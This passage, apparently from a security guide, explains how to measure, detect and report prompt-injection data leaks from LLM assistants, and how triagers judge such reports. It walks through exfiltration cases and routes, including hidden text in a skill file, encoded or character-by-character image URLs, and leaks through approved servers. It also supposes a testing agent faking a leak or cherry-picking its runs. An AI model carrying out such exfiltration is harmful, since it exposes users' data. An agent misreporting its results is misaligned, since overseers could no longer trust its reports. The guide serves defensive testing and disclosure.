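Similarly, in its 2025 tests, CAISI and the UK institute developed new attacks using some of AgentDojo's user tasks and measured them on others that they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Luck during development can't explain the increase, because the attacks were measured on different tasks.

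The reporter should also disclose the earlier versions of the attack they tried. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators who adjust a test repeatedly to record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. The document excludes adversarial testing from its scope, but the advice applies here. A line such as "14 earlier versions, tried 60 times in total with 3 leaks, then 20 runs of the final version with 15 leaks" shows the triager how much work an attacker would need to do.

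### Measuring the whole chain

Testers sometimes measure the steps of an attack separately and multiply the results. Suppose the assistant retrieves the hotel confirmation in 70% of runs and the browser loads an outside image in 60%. Multiplying gives 42%, which is correct only if the two steps are independent. The rate for both could be as high as 60% if they tend to succeed in the same runs, or as low as 30% if they tend to succeed in different ones. Testers can measure the actual rate only by running the whole attack, from the planted email to the receiving server.

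Counting an attempt as a success before it meets every condition also inflates the rate. In the competition, success usually required the agent both to carry out the harmful action and to hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but met both conditions in 8.5%. Which figure matters depends on the claim, since data theft does harm even if the user notices it.

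Starting a run after the planted text has reached the model has the same effect. Every run in the competition began with that text already in the conversation, and the attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. In the mail test, a spam filter might remove the planted email, or the assistant might summarise only the ten latest messages. The tester should count those runs as failed attacks, even though the model never saw the planted email.

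### Retesting after a fix

When a vendor says it has fixed a leak, the reporter usually tries the attack again a few times and sees nothing. What that establishes depends on the number of attempts. If *n* independent attempts produce no successes, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the remaining rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is larger than about 30.

| Attempts without a success | Highest remaining rate not ruled out |
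|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

Five clean runs after a fix are good evidence that it stopped an attack that used to work every time, but almost no evidence that it stopped one that worked 8% of the time. The original success rate is also uncertain if it was measured over only a few runs. Suppose the attack succeeded twice in ten attempts before the fix and never in ten attempts afterwards. If the fix had no effect, two successes in twenty attempts would both fall in the first ten about 24% of the time.

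Clean runs also show only that the tested attack failed under the tested conditions. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, although the same attack worked in a graphical interface. CAISI's increase from 11% to 81% came from new attacks on an unchanged model, so a fix that stops the reported email may not stop a reworded one. A retest should include a few new versions of the attack, and the reporter should record their results separately from the original's.

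#### Telling a fix from a new model

The leak may also have stopped because the provider replaced the model without announcing it. The new model might lower the success rate without removing the weakness, and the rate could rise again with the next version.

Developers who use a model through an API have some ways to detect a change in it. OpenAI's API has offered a "system_fingerprint" field to help them track updates. They can also send the same tiny prompt regularly and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary a little anyway, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows with two weeks of readings from GPT-4.1, so testers need enough readings to distinguish a shift from the usual variation. People who test a finished assistant through its chat page normally see neither the field nor the probabilities.

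The tester can still check the route by which the data left. In the mail example, the tester can act as the victim and ask the assistant to display an image from the receiving server, with a harmless marker in the image's address. If the streamed answer contains the address but the browser no longer requests the image, the vendor has probably blocked the route, and a new model is unlikely to reopen it. If the image loads but the planted email no longer works, the vendor may have changed the model or added a filter for incoming mail, and the tester can't easily tell which. The route is still open in that case, so the leak could return with the next update.

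The vendor can settle the question by running the attack on each combination of the old and new model with the old and new application code:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | The leak should return, which shows that the test still works | No leak means the code change stops the attack |
| **New model** | No leak means the new model resists this attack without the code change | No leak doesn't show which change was responsible |

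An outside tester sees only the last of these four. In the weeks between OpenAI's unannounced fix for ShadowLeak and its acknowledgement, anyone who repeated the attack would have seen it fail without knowing whether OpenAI had repaired the product, OpenAI had changed the model, or the attack had failed by chance. Vendors could prevent this by telling reporters when they install a fix and which component they changed. tianpan.co adds that if the fix only makes the attack less likely, the vendor should publish the remaining success rate instead of implying that it is zero.

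## Searching logs for signs of a leak

A fix stops later leaks but doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw beforehand. To find out, the vendor or deployer has to search its existing logs. The usual first step is a pattern search, in which a program picks out the entries that contain a certain phrase or text of a certain form, such as the address of an image on an outside server.

It is tempting to conclude that a match means a leak and that no match means no leak. Both conclusions need further evidence.

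### Matches without leaks and leaks without matches

Suppose the company behind the fictional mail assistant searches its logs for a phrase common in planted instructions. One match is a security newsletter quoting the phrase as a warning, and several others are tests by the company's own staff. Another is a real attack email meant to steal data, but the assistant ignored it and summarised the day's mail as usual, so no data leaked.

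To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to read each entry and establish who wrote the text, whether the model acted on it, and whether a request carrying data followed. The last is harder to establish in a real attack than in a test because the receiving server belongs to the attacker, so the investigator can't read its log as a tester could. If the victim's browser requested the image, the mail company's servers have no record of the request either. The company can see that the assistant wrote the image's address, but it needs the victim's browser or network records to show that the data left.

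A search can find nothing even when an injection or leak has occurred. A search for exact words misses the same instruction in different words or another language, as well as data that the model encoded before sending it, as in ShadowLeak. A program that checks each answer separately will miss a password leaked one letter at a time. No search can find something that the application never logged, such as tool call arguments when the developer left content capture off.

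### How accurate text searches are

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, compared five ways of detecting planted text that tries to make an agent reveal a credential, such as a password or access key. They took the attacks from public test collections and ran them on Qwen-7B, an open model. Four of the methods examined the text the model wrote. The fifth was a classifier that read the model's internal activations before the model wrote anything.

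| Method | How it works | AUROC | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring search | Looks for an exact string | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Fuzzy search | Allows small differences | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Embedding comparison | Turns text into lists of numbers and compares their meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard | A language model trained to recognise unsafe text | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
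| Activation classifier | Reads the model's internal state | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

AUROC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Substring search had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a method flags. Chauhan and Revankar measured it on 1,000 harmless prompts, so a rate of 8% means about 80 false alarms. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 6.5% and 9.8%. The difference between substring search and embedding comparison may therefore be due to chance.

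F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alerts that are real, with recall *R*, the share of attacks that the method catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 0.51 could mean that a search catches 36% of attacks and is right in 90% of its alerts, or that it catches about half of attacks and is right in about half of its alerts. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the data. Attacks are much rarer in a real log than in the test, so the same search would score far lower there.

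The paper doesn't state whether the researchers left out attacks that the model resisted. If they included them, they would have counted a text search as wrong for finding nothing when nothing had leaked. The researchers call their figures controlled-lab results and warn against treating them as guarantees. The activation classifier did best by far, but it is little use for searching old logs because it needs access to the model's internals while the model is running, and applications don't normally store activations.

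#### Fake credentials as alarms

A company can also plant fake credentials in a live system and search the output for them. In a separate comparison that combined several attack collections, this method raised no false alarms but caught only 30% of attacks. A match is therefore very strong evidence that the model released the planted string, but finding no match does little to rule out an attack.

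One reason is that the attacker may take a real credential instead. If the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and the attacker picks one at random, Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of detection as

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the search misses a fake credential that has leaked. With one real password, three fakes and a β of 1%, the chance is about 74%. If something in the context reveals which password works, the attacker can avoid the fakes and the chance falls towards zero.

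Adding a filter on incoming text raised detection from 30% to 82%, but it also raised the false positive rate from zero to 15%.

#### Leaks spread over several turns

To test detection of slow leaks, Chauhan and Revankar built 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. In four to eight turns of each conversation, an attacker tried to extract a little of a secret. Substring search detected none of the 50, the search for fake credentials detected three, and LlamaGuard, checking one turn at a time, detected six.

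The researchers' own method estimates how much each answer reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation. It detected 45 of the 50 attack conversations and blocked no harmless ones. In the five it missed, the attacks came near the beginning, and the conversations ended before the total reached the alarm level. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation. The test set is small, and the researchers wrote it themselves, so the 90% detection rate may not hold elsewhere.

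Searching each log entry for a whole secret fails when the secret is split across entries. For example, a search for a password can't find it in twenty answers that each contain one character. An investigator can partly correct for this by grouping the entries by conversation and joining the answers, or the outgoing addresses, in order before searching.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate search produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose a log contains 100,000 outputs, of which ten are leaks, and the search has a false positive rate of 8%. It will flag about 8,000 of the 99,990 harmless outputs. If it also catches all ten leaks, the share of alerts that are real is

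10 / (10 + 0.08 × 99,990) ≈ 0.12%

or about one in 800. If it catches only five, the share is half that. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 267 hours.

Embedding comparison wouldn't help here, despite its higher AUROC. At its 9% false positive rate, it would flag about 9,000 harmless outputs. The company could make either method stricter, but would then miss more leaks.

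The false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for half the alerts to be real. A test on 1,000 harmless outputs is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the test produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in this log.

Adding a condition that doesn't depend on wording is often more productive. For example, the company could keep only the alerts where the application contacted an outside server within a minute of the answer. If 1% of the false alarms met that condition by chance, about 80 would remain, which one person could check in an afternoon. But the condition would also discard any leak whose outgoing request the company didn't log.

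Text planted in logs can mislead a language model that reads them. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with evidence from a seized device. Someone should therefore check the model's findings against the original records.

### Leaks to approved addresses

Another common search is for connections to unfamiliar servers, but it would have found nothing in the Claude Cowork leak that PromptArmor demonstrated in January 2026.

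In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files. The user then uploaded a Word document that appeared to be a "skill", a file of instructions that Claude can reuse. The document also contained instructions in white, one-point text. When the user asked for an analysis of the property files, Claude ran a command that uploaded one of them, a loan estimate, to Anthropic's API using the attacker's access key. The estimate contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve the upload.

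Anthropic's API was on the list of approved addresses, as it was in Johann Rehberger's earlier attack on Claude. In a log of server names, the theft would therefore have looked like ordinary use of Claude.

A more useful search would check whether the access key in each upload belongs to the user's own account. The user could see the key in the command by expanding a section of the Cowork window. Anthropic could search more broadly for uploads from one customer's session into another customer's account. Some matches might be innocent, such as those from a developer with separate work and personal accounts, but there should be far fewer matches than uploads.

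SearchLeak creates a similar difficulty, because the victim's browser contacted Bing and only Bing's servers contacted the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, advises administrators to review abnormal connections to Bing's image service. In an organisation where people use Bing every day, the server's name alone won't show which connections are abnormal. Administrators need the full URL, to check whether it passes an outside address to Bing, and a record of the page that made the request.

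Varonis recommends searching for the links themselves, especially Copilot search addresses that contain HTML tags or instructions to put data in an image. Such a search can reveal an attempt even if the outgoing request is missing, but it can also match a link that nobody clicked or one that a security team sent as a test.

### When finding nothing is meaningful

A search that finds nothing is useful evidence only if the application would have logged the event, the company still has the logs, and the search can find known examples of the leak.

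The first two conditions limit the share of leaks that any search can find. Suppose the mail assistant's flaw existed for 180 days, but the company keeps answers for only 60 days and stores one conversation in ten. If leaks were spread evenly over that time, about 3% of them would be in the log. Even if a perfect search found no leaks, the company would still know almost nothing about the conversations missing from the log.

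The company can check the third condition with a seeded search, in which it creates leaks on purpose and sees whether the search finds them.

#### A seeded search for the mail assistant

Suppose the mail company now stores every answer for 60 days. It has fixed the flaw and wants to know whether anyone exploited it during that time. It searches the stored answers and flags any with an image address that points to an outside server and contains a string from the user's mail.

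One engineer produces 40 leaks between test accounts, using an isolated copy of the old version with the same filters and logging settings. The engineer has to run the whole application, because typing examples directly into the log would test the search but not the logging. A colleague who doesn't know which entries are leaks then runs the search. Afterwards, the company adds a step that decodes Base64, and the engineer produces a fresh set of 40 in case the new step only works on the first examples. The results might look like this:

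| How the data left | Leaks in each set | Found by the first search | Found after adding decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, in one image address | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Encoded in Base64, in one image address | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One character per image address | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| In an answer that a filter then replaced with a refusal | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The two failures have different causes. The company could find the single characters by joining the addresses from each conversation. It can't find the replaced answers because the log kept only the refusals. Better logging would help with future leaks but not with the past 60 days.

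The improved search found 20 of 40 leaks, but the company should report the result for each method separately because the overall rate of 50% is misleading. An attacker who has found a working method will probably keep using it, so a hundred leaks sent one character at a time would all escape. If each leak instead had an independent 50% chance of detection, five leaks would all escape only about 3% of the time. Finding all ten leaks sent by one method doesn't prove that the search will always catch that method, since the exact 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 74%.

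The company also needs to test the search on ordinary answers. Newsletters often contain images whose addresses include a long code for each subscriber. If the assistant displays a newsletter's logo, the code in its address will match the user's mail, and the search will flag the image. The company can exclude images whose complete address already appeared in the email, because the assistant hasn't added anything to those addresses.

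The reporter's original test runs can serve as extra seeds, since they happened on the live product before the fix and the reporter has a list of their times and markers. The company should look for them with the general search rather than by marker, because a real victim's data won't contain a marker. If the search doesn't return them, the company should find out why before it draws any conclusion about other users.

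After this work, the company could say that it had searched 60 days of complete answers and found no image address containing unchanged or Base64-encoded text from a user's mail. It should add that the search couldn't detect data sent one character at a time or in answers that a filter had replaced.

### Statements of "no evidence of exploitation"

Public statements about exploitation are rarely this specific. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, the catalogue entry for EchoLeak, an attack that could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the victim. The next day, *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported that there was no evidence of malicious exploitation.

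Someone could write such a sentence after a thorough search of complete logs or after no search at all. A lack of user complaints would add little evidence in this case, because a victim who did nothing unusual would have nothing to notice.

Windows Central reported that security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it in May. A useful log search would have to cover the whole period from when the flaw first appeared until the fix. The article mentions a lack of evidence of real-world exploitation, but that does not establish its headline's claim that "there was no data breach".

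The date of a statement also matters. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment of EchoLeak in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency marked exploitation as "none". The agency recorded this on 14 June 2025, three days after Microsoft published the entry. The database updated its page in November 2026, but the assessment still reflects what the agency knew in the first week after publication.

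A claim about SearchLeak seems to have become broader when a second publisher repeated it. The Hacker News wrote that Varonis had presented a proof of concept, "not observed exploitation". That describes what Varonis published, and Varonis had no access to Microsoft's logs. ThaiCERT's notice states that there were no reports of active exploitation. The notice gives The Hacker News as its source, so the two amount to one confirmation, though someone who found both might count them as independent.

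Microsoft's entry marking SearchLeak as not exploited is stronger evidence, because Microsoft could search the relevant records. Its value still depends on whether Microsoft searched them and what a search could have found.

### The EU's test for active exploitation

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected hardware sold in the EU to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. Under the Act's text on EUR-Lex, a flaw meets that definition only if there is "reliable evidence" that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission.

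The manufacturer reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, confirms that the platform is running and that these deadlines apply:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the exploitation | An early warning |
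| 72 hours after becoming aware | General information about the product, the flaw, the exploit and any protective measures |
| 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | A final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the fix and, where known, the attacker |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. A researcher's demonstration doesn't start these deadlines, even if it proves that the mail assistant leaks data, because the Act's introductory text excludes flaws found through good-faith testing.

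The definition doesn't specify what makes evidence reliable. SAFECode, a software industry body, lists several strong signs, including a confirmed compromise of customer systems, monitoring data that shows attempts succeeding, and forensic evidence that links a breach to the flaw. A log entry that matches a suspicious phrase isn't one of them. For the mail assistant, much better evidence would be a stranger's email containing the instructions, an answer that put the user's data in a web address on the stranger's server, and a network record of the browser requesting that address.

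#### When the clock starts

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day (2026), a law firm, expects regulators to rely on it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guide adds that the reporting platform doesn't yet record when that happened, so the manufacturer needs its own records to show that it met the deadline. A company that searches its logs should therefore record when it found and examined each match, and what it concluded.

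Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, warns that a customer's complaint or a news story can also start the time limit for reporting. Under the Commission's test, the complaint alone is probably not enough, but it may be once the company has checked it and found it credible.

The duty can also apply to old events. ENISA says a manufacturer doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026, but must report exploitation it discovers after that date, even if it knew about the flaw earlier. If the mail company searches its logs in December and finds a theft from August, the 24 hours start in December.

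Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act doesn't require manufacturers to search their older products for exploitation. A company that keeps few logs and never searches them is therefore less likely to have anything to report.

#### Which assistants the Act covers

Many LLM applications may fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves. Software that runs only on the provider's servers is usually outside it, so an assistant that people use only through a website may be exempt. An assistant with a desktop or phone app is more likely to be covered, and the Act can then also apply to the maker's servers if the app needs them to perform one of its functions.

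The catalogue entry for EchoLeak labels the affected product an "exclusively hosted service", so a similar flaw might not trigger the duty to notify today. The lack of an EU notification is weak evidence that nobody exploited a flaw, because the product may be exempt or its maker may never have looked for signs of exploitation. Outsiders also may not hear of a notification, since the Act requires the platform to keep notifications confidential, especially before a fix is available.

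## Writing the report and judging it

A vendor often has no reason to search its logs until someone sends in a report and a triager believes it. By then the tester has collected emails, traffic captures and server logs, but the triager is unfamiliar with them and has other reports waiting. The report therefore has to help the triager find the relevant records quickly and check them easily.

### What the report should contain

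In its bounty rules, Google asks reporters to be succinct and tells them that a short proof of concept is worth more than a video explaining the consequences. A report of a leak from an LLM application can usually fit on two pages, with the records attached. This order works well:

1. The claim, in one sentence that names what the attacker sends, what data leaves and where it goes.
2. The product and its version, with the test dates, the account type and any settings that matter.
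3. The starting positions, meaning what the attacker has and knows, and what the victim has to do.
4. The steps, starting from a clean account.
5. The expected result and the observed result.
6. An evidence index that lists each file, its hash and the line or entry to look at.
7. The number of attempts and successes, including earlier versions of the attack.
8. The control runs and their results.
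9. The known gaps.

For ordinary software, Microsoft asks for reproduction steps that work on a fresh install. The nearest equivalent for a hosted assistant is a new account with no old conversations or saved memories.

Describing the expected result takes more thought for an LLM application than for most software. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* (Microsoft Security Response Center) includes a sample report about a Windows flaw that covers it in one sentence, because Windows was supposed to block the action. A mail assistant is supposed to read mail and display images, so the reporter has to explain why doing both was wrong this time. This is easier if the vendor has published a rule against what happened. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* advises companies to write down what their assistant must not do, such as access other users' data. If the vendor has no such rule, the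 reporter can point out that the victim asked only for a summary.

Listing the gaps in the evidence saves the triager time, though reporters may worry that it weakens the report. If the reporter writes "The mailbox search ran on your servers, and this is the conversation's ID," the triager knows which record to look up. If the reporter instead claims to have proved every step, the triager has to find the gap alone and may then doubt the rest of the report.

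The report should also separate observations, inferences and speculation. "The receiving server logged a request containing k7q2m9x4tb3z" is an observation. "The assistant read the hotel confirmation" is an inference from the marker. "An attacker could steal passwords in the same way" is speculation until someone tests it.

Google judges a flaw by the impact the reporter demonstrated. It also says its reward panel considers the maximum impact and often pays more for useful reports from people who couldn't fully analyse it, so a reporter has little to gain from speculating or exaggerating.

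#### A standard form for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws in March 2025. An ordinary vulnerability report describes the product, the weakness and an exploit that triggers it. The proposed form adds fields for the session's ID, when the flaw appeared, how common it is and the policy it violates. For hazards that appear in only some of a model's outputs, the reporter is asked for examples and a statistical argument. Longpre and colleagues also want a way to send one report to every developer whose system may have the same flaw.

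The session and prevalence fields suit prompt injection well. Radware and Varonis both published convincing attacks without reporting the number of attempts, and a form with a field for that number would have made the omission obvious. Vendors' own rules include some of the same fields. Microsoft, for example, requests a conversation ID for Copilot, but that doesn't show that it adopted the proposal.

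### How programmes pay for quality

On 20 October 2026, Microsoft replaced its high, medium and low quality grades for Copilot reports with two grades (Microsoft, 2026). The table shows what each grade requires and, for Microsoft's grades, how much Microsoft pays for a critical information disclosure. Google's multipliers come from the rules of its general bounty programme as of February 2025.

| Programme | Grade | What the report needs | Payment |
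|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, until October 2026 | High | A reliable, minimal proof of concept and a detailed, correct analysis | $12,000 |
| | Medium | A reliable, minimal proof of concept | $8,000 |
| | Low | Enough information to reproduce the flaw | $4,000 |
| Microsoft Copilot, since October 2026 | Complete | Every required element | $12,000 |
| | Not Complete | One or more elements missing | $1,200 |
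| Google | Exceptional | A good report plus a root-cause analysis and a proposed fix or mitigation | 1.5 times the standard reward |
| | Good | Several of: an accurate description, an effective proof of concept, reliable steps, a short analysis of impact | The standard reward |
| | Low | Anything less | Half the standard reward |

Google's standard reward for a flaw that sends a user's saved address to a third party was $13,337. An exceptional report of the same flaw would earn about $20,000, and a poor one about $6,700.

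Under Microsoft's new system, a reporter with a working attack but no detailed analysis, who could once expect $8,000, may now get $1,200. A report must include the steps to reproduce the attack, the type of vulnerability, the affected version, the attack conditions, the impact and, as far as possible, the root cause. The root cause is hard to identify for an outsider who can't see the application's code, but the reporter can still name the part that let the data out and describe the test that isolated it, such as loading a harmless image from the receiving server without any planted text.

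Microsoft also asks for a "reliable" proof of concept but doesn't specify a minimum success rate. An attack that works in 13 of 20 runs might or might not qualify, so the reporter should state the count and let the triager judge. Under the old definitions, "minimized" meant removing every redundant instruction, which is simple when a program either crashes or doesn't. This is harder for a prompt injection because cutting a sentence from a planted email can change how often the attack works, so the reporter has to measure the shortened version again.

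Microsoft bases the grade on what the reporter first submits. That discourages people from reporting early and sending the evidence later, which Microsoft's bounty guidelines otherwise allow. A tester who prepares the markers, captures and control runs in advance can avoid most of this conflict between speed and completeness. A Complete grade doesn't determine the severity or guarantee payment, since Microsoft assesses both separately.

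### How machine-written reports changed triage

Anyone who grades reports on completeness assumes that a detailed report took effort to produce. Language models have made detail easy to produce, and the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have described how this affects their work.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week and quickly dismissing most of them. Some were entirely fictional. His slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one that blamed a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugger session, crash and processor data. Microsoft's old quality definitions preferred debugger output to less detailed evidence, but a model can write convincing debugger output without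 running anything.

Stenberg first required reporters to declare any use of AI on a form. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banning people didn't help much either, because they could open a new account the next day. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying bounties.

The reports then became better and more numerous. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg dates the change to March, when curl returned to the HackerOne reporting platform. Models were improving at the same time as the payments ended, so we can't tell from curl's experience which mattered more. By October the team was receiving about ten reports a day (*[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Stenberg now objects to calling them slop, and in *ignore the slop* (2026) he describes them as "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

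Accurate reports take longer to process than nonsense ones. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, a change that *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) attributes entirely to the number of reports.

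In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that each claim came with a program to reproduce it, and many with a suggested fix. According to the post, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

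41 of the 45 described a real defect, but only five had the security impact claimed. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the overstatement was small. A triager of prompt injection reports should expect the same kind of error. An AI-written report may contain genuine records of the assistant following a stranger's instructions, but describe this as data theft.

Working code can also mislead. Ayoub (2026), in *How to use AI for improved vulnerability report writing*, a guide from the bounty platform Intigriti, gives the example of an AI-written firewall attack that starts the product without switching on its rules. The attack runs, but only against a configuration no customer would use. The equivalent for a mail assistant would be an attack on a copy that the reporter's AI built without a mail filter or image restrictions. Ayoub also warns that a model may alter a working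 proof of concept while writing it up, so the reporter has to run the final version exactly as it appears in the report.

Some programmes have begun to rely more on who sends a report. GitHub planned to split its bounty programme in July 2026 into a public tier and an invitation-only tier that pays roughly three to four times as much, according to TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A researcher's good record may predict a good report, but a newcomer who has found a real leak has no record and depends on evidence the vendor can check.

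### Whether the prompt is evidence

In the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, Mikaël Barbero argues that when an AI agent finds a flaw, the prompt that started its search is part of the evidence. He means the reporter's instructions to their own AI, not text planted in the product under test. He calls the finished report the agent's summary, which may leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts. He wants reporters to disclose the prompt, the model, the material and tools it had access to, the number of runs and whether anyone independently verified the result. He still finds reproduction steps useful, but no longer sufficient.

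The opposing view is that only the system's behaviour counts. If a marker moves from a private message to a stranger's server, but not in the control runs, the leak is real whether the tester used a careful prompt, a careless one or none. Stenberg takes a similar position, writing that curl can't ignore a proven vulnerability just because of the technology used to find it.

The second view is right about how to establish that a flaw exists. A prompt is also poor evidence because a reporter can write a respectable one afterwards, the vendor can't check it, and rerunning it may produce a different result. The failure of curl's AI declaration suggests that many people will give whatever answer gets their report read.

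But Barbero's list becomes important when an AI agent both runs the test and writes the report. Suppose a tester tells an agent to create the marker, plant the email, operate the victim's account and read the receiving server's log. The agent knows the marker and can open web addresses, so it could request the finished address itself, perhaps to check that the server is working, and then report the visit as a leak. Anyone who has the agent's instructions and the full record of its tool calls can check for this. The tester can prevent it by giving the marker and access to the victim's account only to a separate program that the agent can't control.

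The number of runs also matters because an agent can try hundreds of planted texts overnight and report only the one that happened to work best. A triager should therefore always ask how many texts and runs were tried, and should ask for the agent's records if an agent took part in the test. A missing prompt alone is no reason to reject a leak that the vendor can reproduce.

### What a reporter can fake

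Nearly everything a reporter submits is a file that the reporter could have edited. The useful question for a triager is which files have a counterpart that the reporter doesn't control:

| What the reporter sends | How someone could fake it | What the vendor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or transcript | Edit the page or ask a model to write one | The stored conversation, if the vendor keeps the text |
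| Planted email | Write the headers by hand | The mail system's delivery record and stored copy |
| Browser traffic | Edit the HAR file | The vendor's records of requests to its own servers |
| Receiving server's log | Add a line | Outgoing requests from the vendor's servers, or a blind test with the vendor's own marker |
| Count of attempts | Invent it or leave out failures | The number of conversations in the test account during those hours |
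| Prompt given to the reporter's AI | Write one afterwards | Nothing |

A triager can check the claimed number of attempts against the conversations in the victim account. If a report claims 20 runs, each in a new conversation, the account should have at least 20 conversations from that period. If it has 70, the triager should ask about the other 50, which may be control runs.

A conversation ID is valuable because it points to records the reporter can't edit. During its event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, Microsoft also asked reporters to click the "thumbs down" button under the answer and enter the words "MSRC report" with the ID. This added a note from inside the product to the written report. Such a note would be hard to produce for a conversation that never happened, though it didn't prove a leak.

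A vendor's records can be incomplete too. TechInformed reported that Microsoft's audit log for Copilot leaves out the full answer. A triager who finds no image address in the log therefore can't tell from that whether the reporter's screenshot is genuine. Accusing someone of fabrication requires a contradiction, such as a stored answer that differs from the one in the report.

### The triager's decisions

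The order of the checks matters because the later ones take more time:

| Step | Question | If the answer is no or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Do the rules cover this product and this kind of harm, and is the report new? | Close it and quote the rule, or link it to the earlier report |
| Completeness | Could a colleague repeat the test and find the conversation from the report alone? | Request the missing items in one message |
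| Authenticity | Do the records agree with one another and with the vendor's own? | Ask for the original files or run a blind test |
| Reproduction | Does the leak happen again under the stated conditions? | Compare the conditions, check for product changes and run more attempts |
| Impact | What can an attacker take, from whom, and what must the victim do? | Accept the part that the evidence supports |

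Duplicate reports have become more common because several people may run similar tools on the same product. A second report of a known leak can contain a record missing from the first, such as the streamed response, so the triager should read it before closing it.

The triager should request only evidence that the reporter can supply. An outside tester can provide the original email, the server log, the count of attempts or another control run, but not the application trace. Asking for the trace would stall a valid report. The triager can also use a specific question to check whether the reporter ran the attack. Someone who did can quickly send the third run's full request from the server log. Ayoub warns reporters against letting a chatbot answer such questions, because its reply may not address them at all.

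Checking internal records makes sense once the report includes a conversation ID or an exact time, or when the only missing record is one the vendor holds. The vendor should save a copy of the relevant logs as soon as the report arrives, since they may expire before triage ends. If the report suggests that users are receiving strangers' data, the vendor should check the logs first, even if the report is badly written.

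A triager can close a report when a published rule excludes it, when the records contradict it, or when the reporter doesn't answer and the vendor's records contain nothing to support it. The triager should state which of these applies in the closing message. Failing to reproduce the leak isn't enough on its own to justify closing a report, particularly after only a handful of attempts or a product update.

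Once a report passes these steps, the vendor and the reporter can check their understanding of the flaw by trying to fix it. Partly for this reason, curl's security team works with the reporter to agree on the severity and develop a first patch. An engineer could block outside images in a test copy of the mail assistant and see whether the leak stops.

### Two reports on the mail assistant

The fictional webmail company receives this report on a Monday:

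> **CRITICAL: Full mailbox compromise through AI prompt injection**
>
> The mail assistant has a severe vulnerability that lets attackers exfiltrate passwords, bank details and entire mailboxes. Pasting a specially written email into the chat makes the assistant reveal the confidential booking reference HX4471. The attached screenshot shows the assistant confirming that it has sent this reference to an external server. The attack succeeds 100% of the time and could affect every customer.

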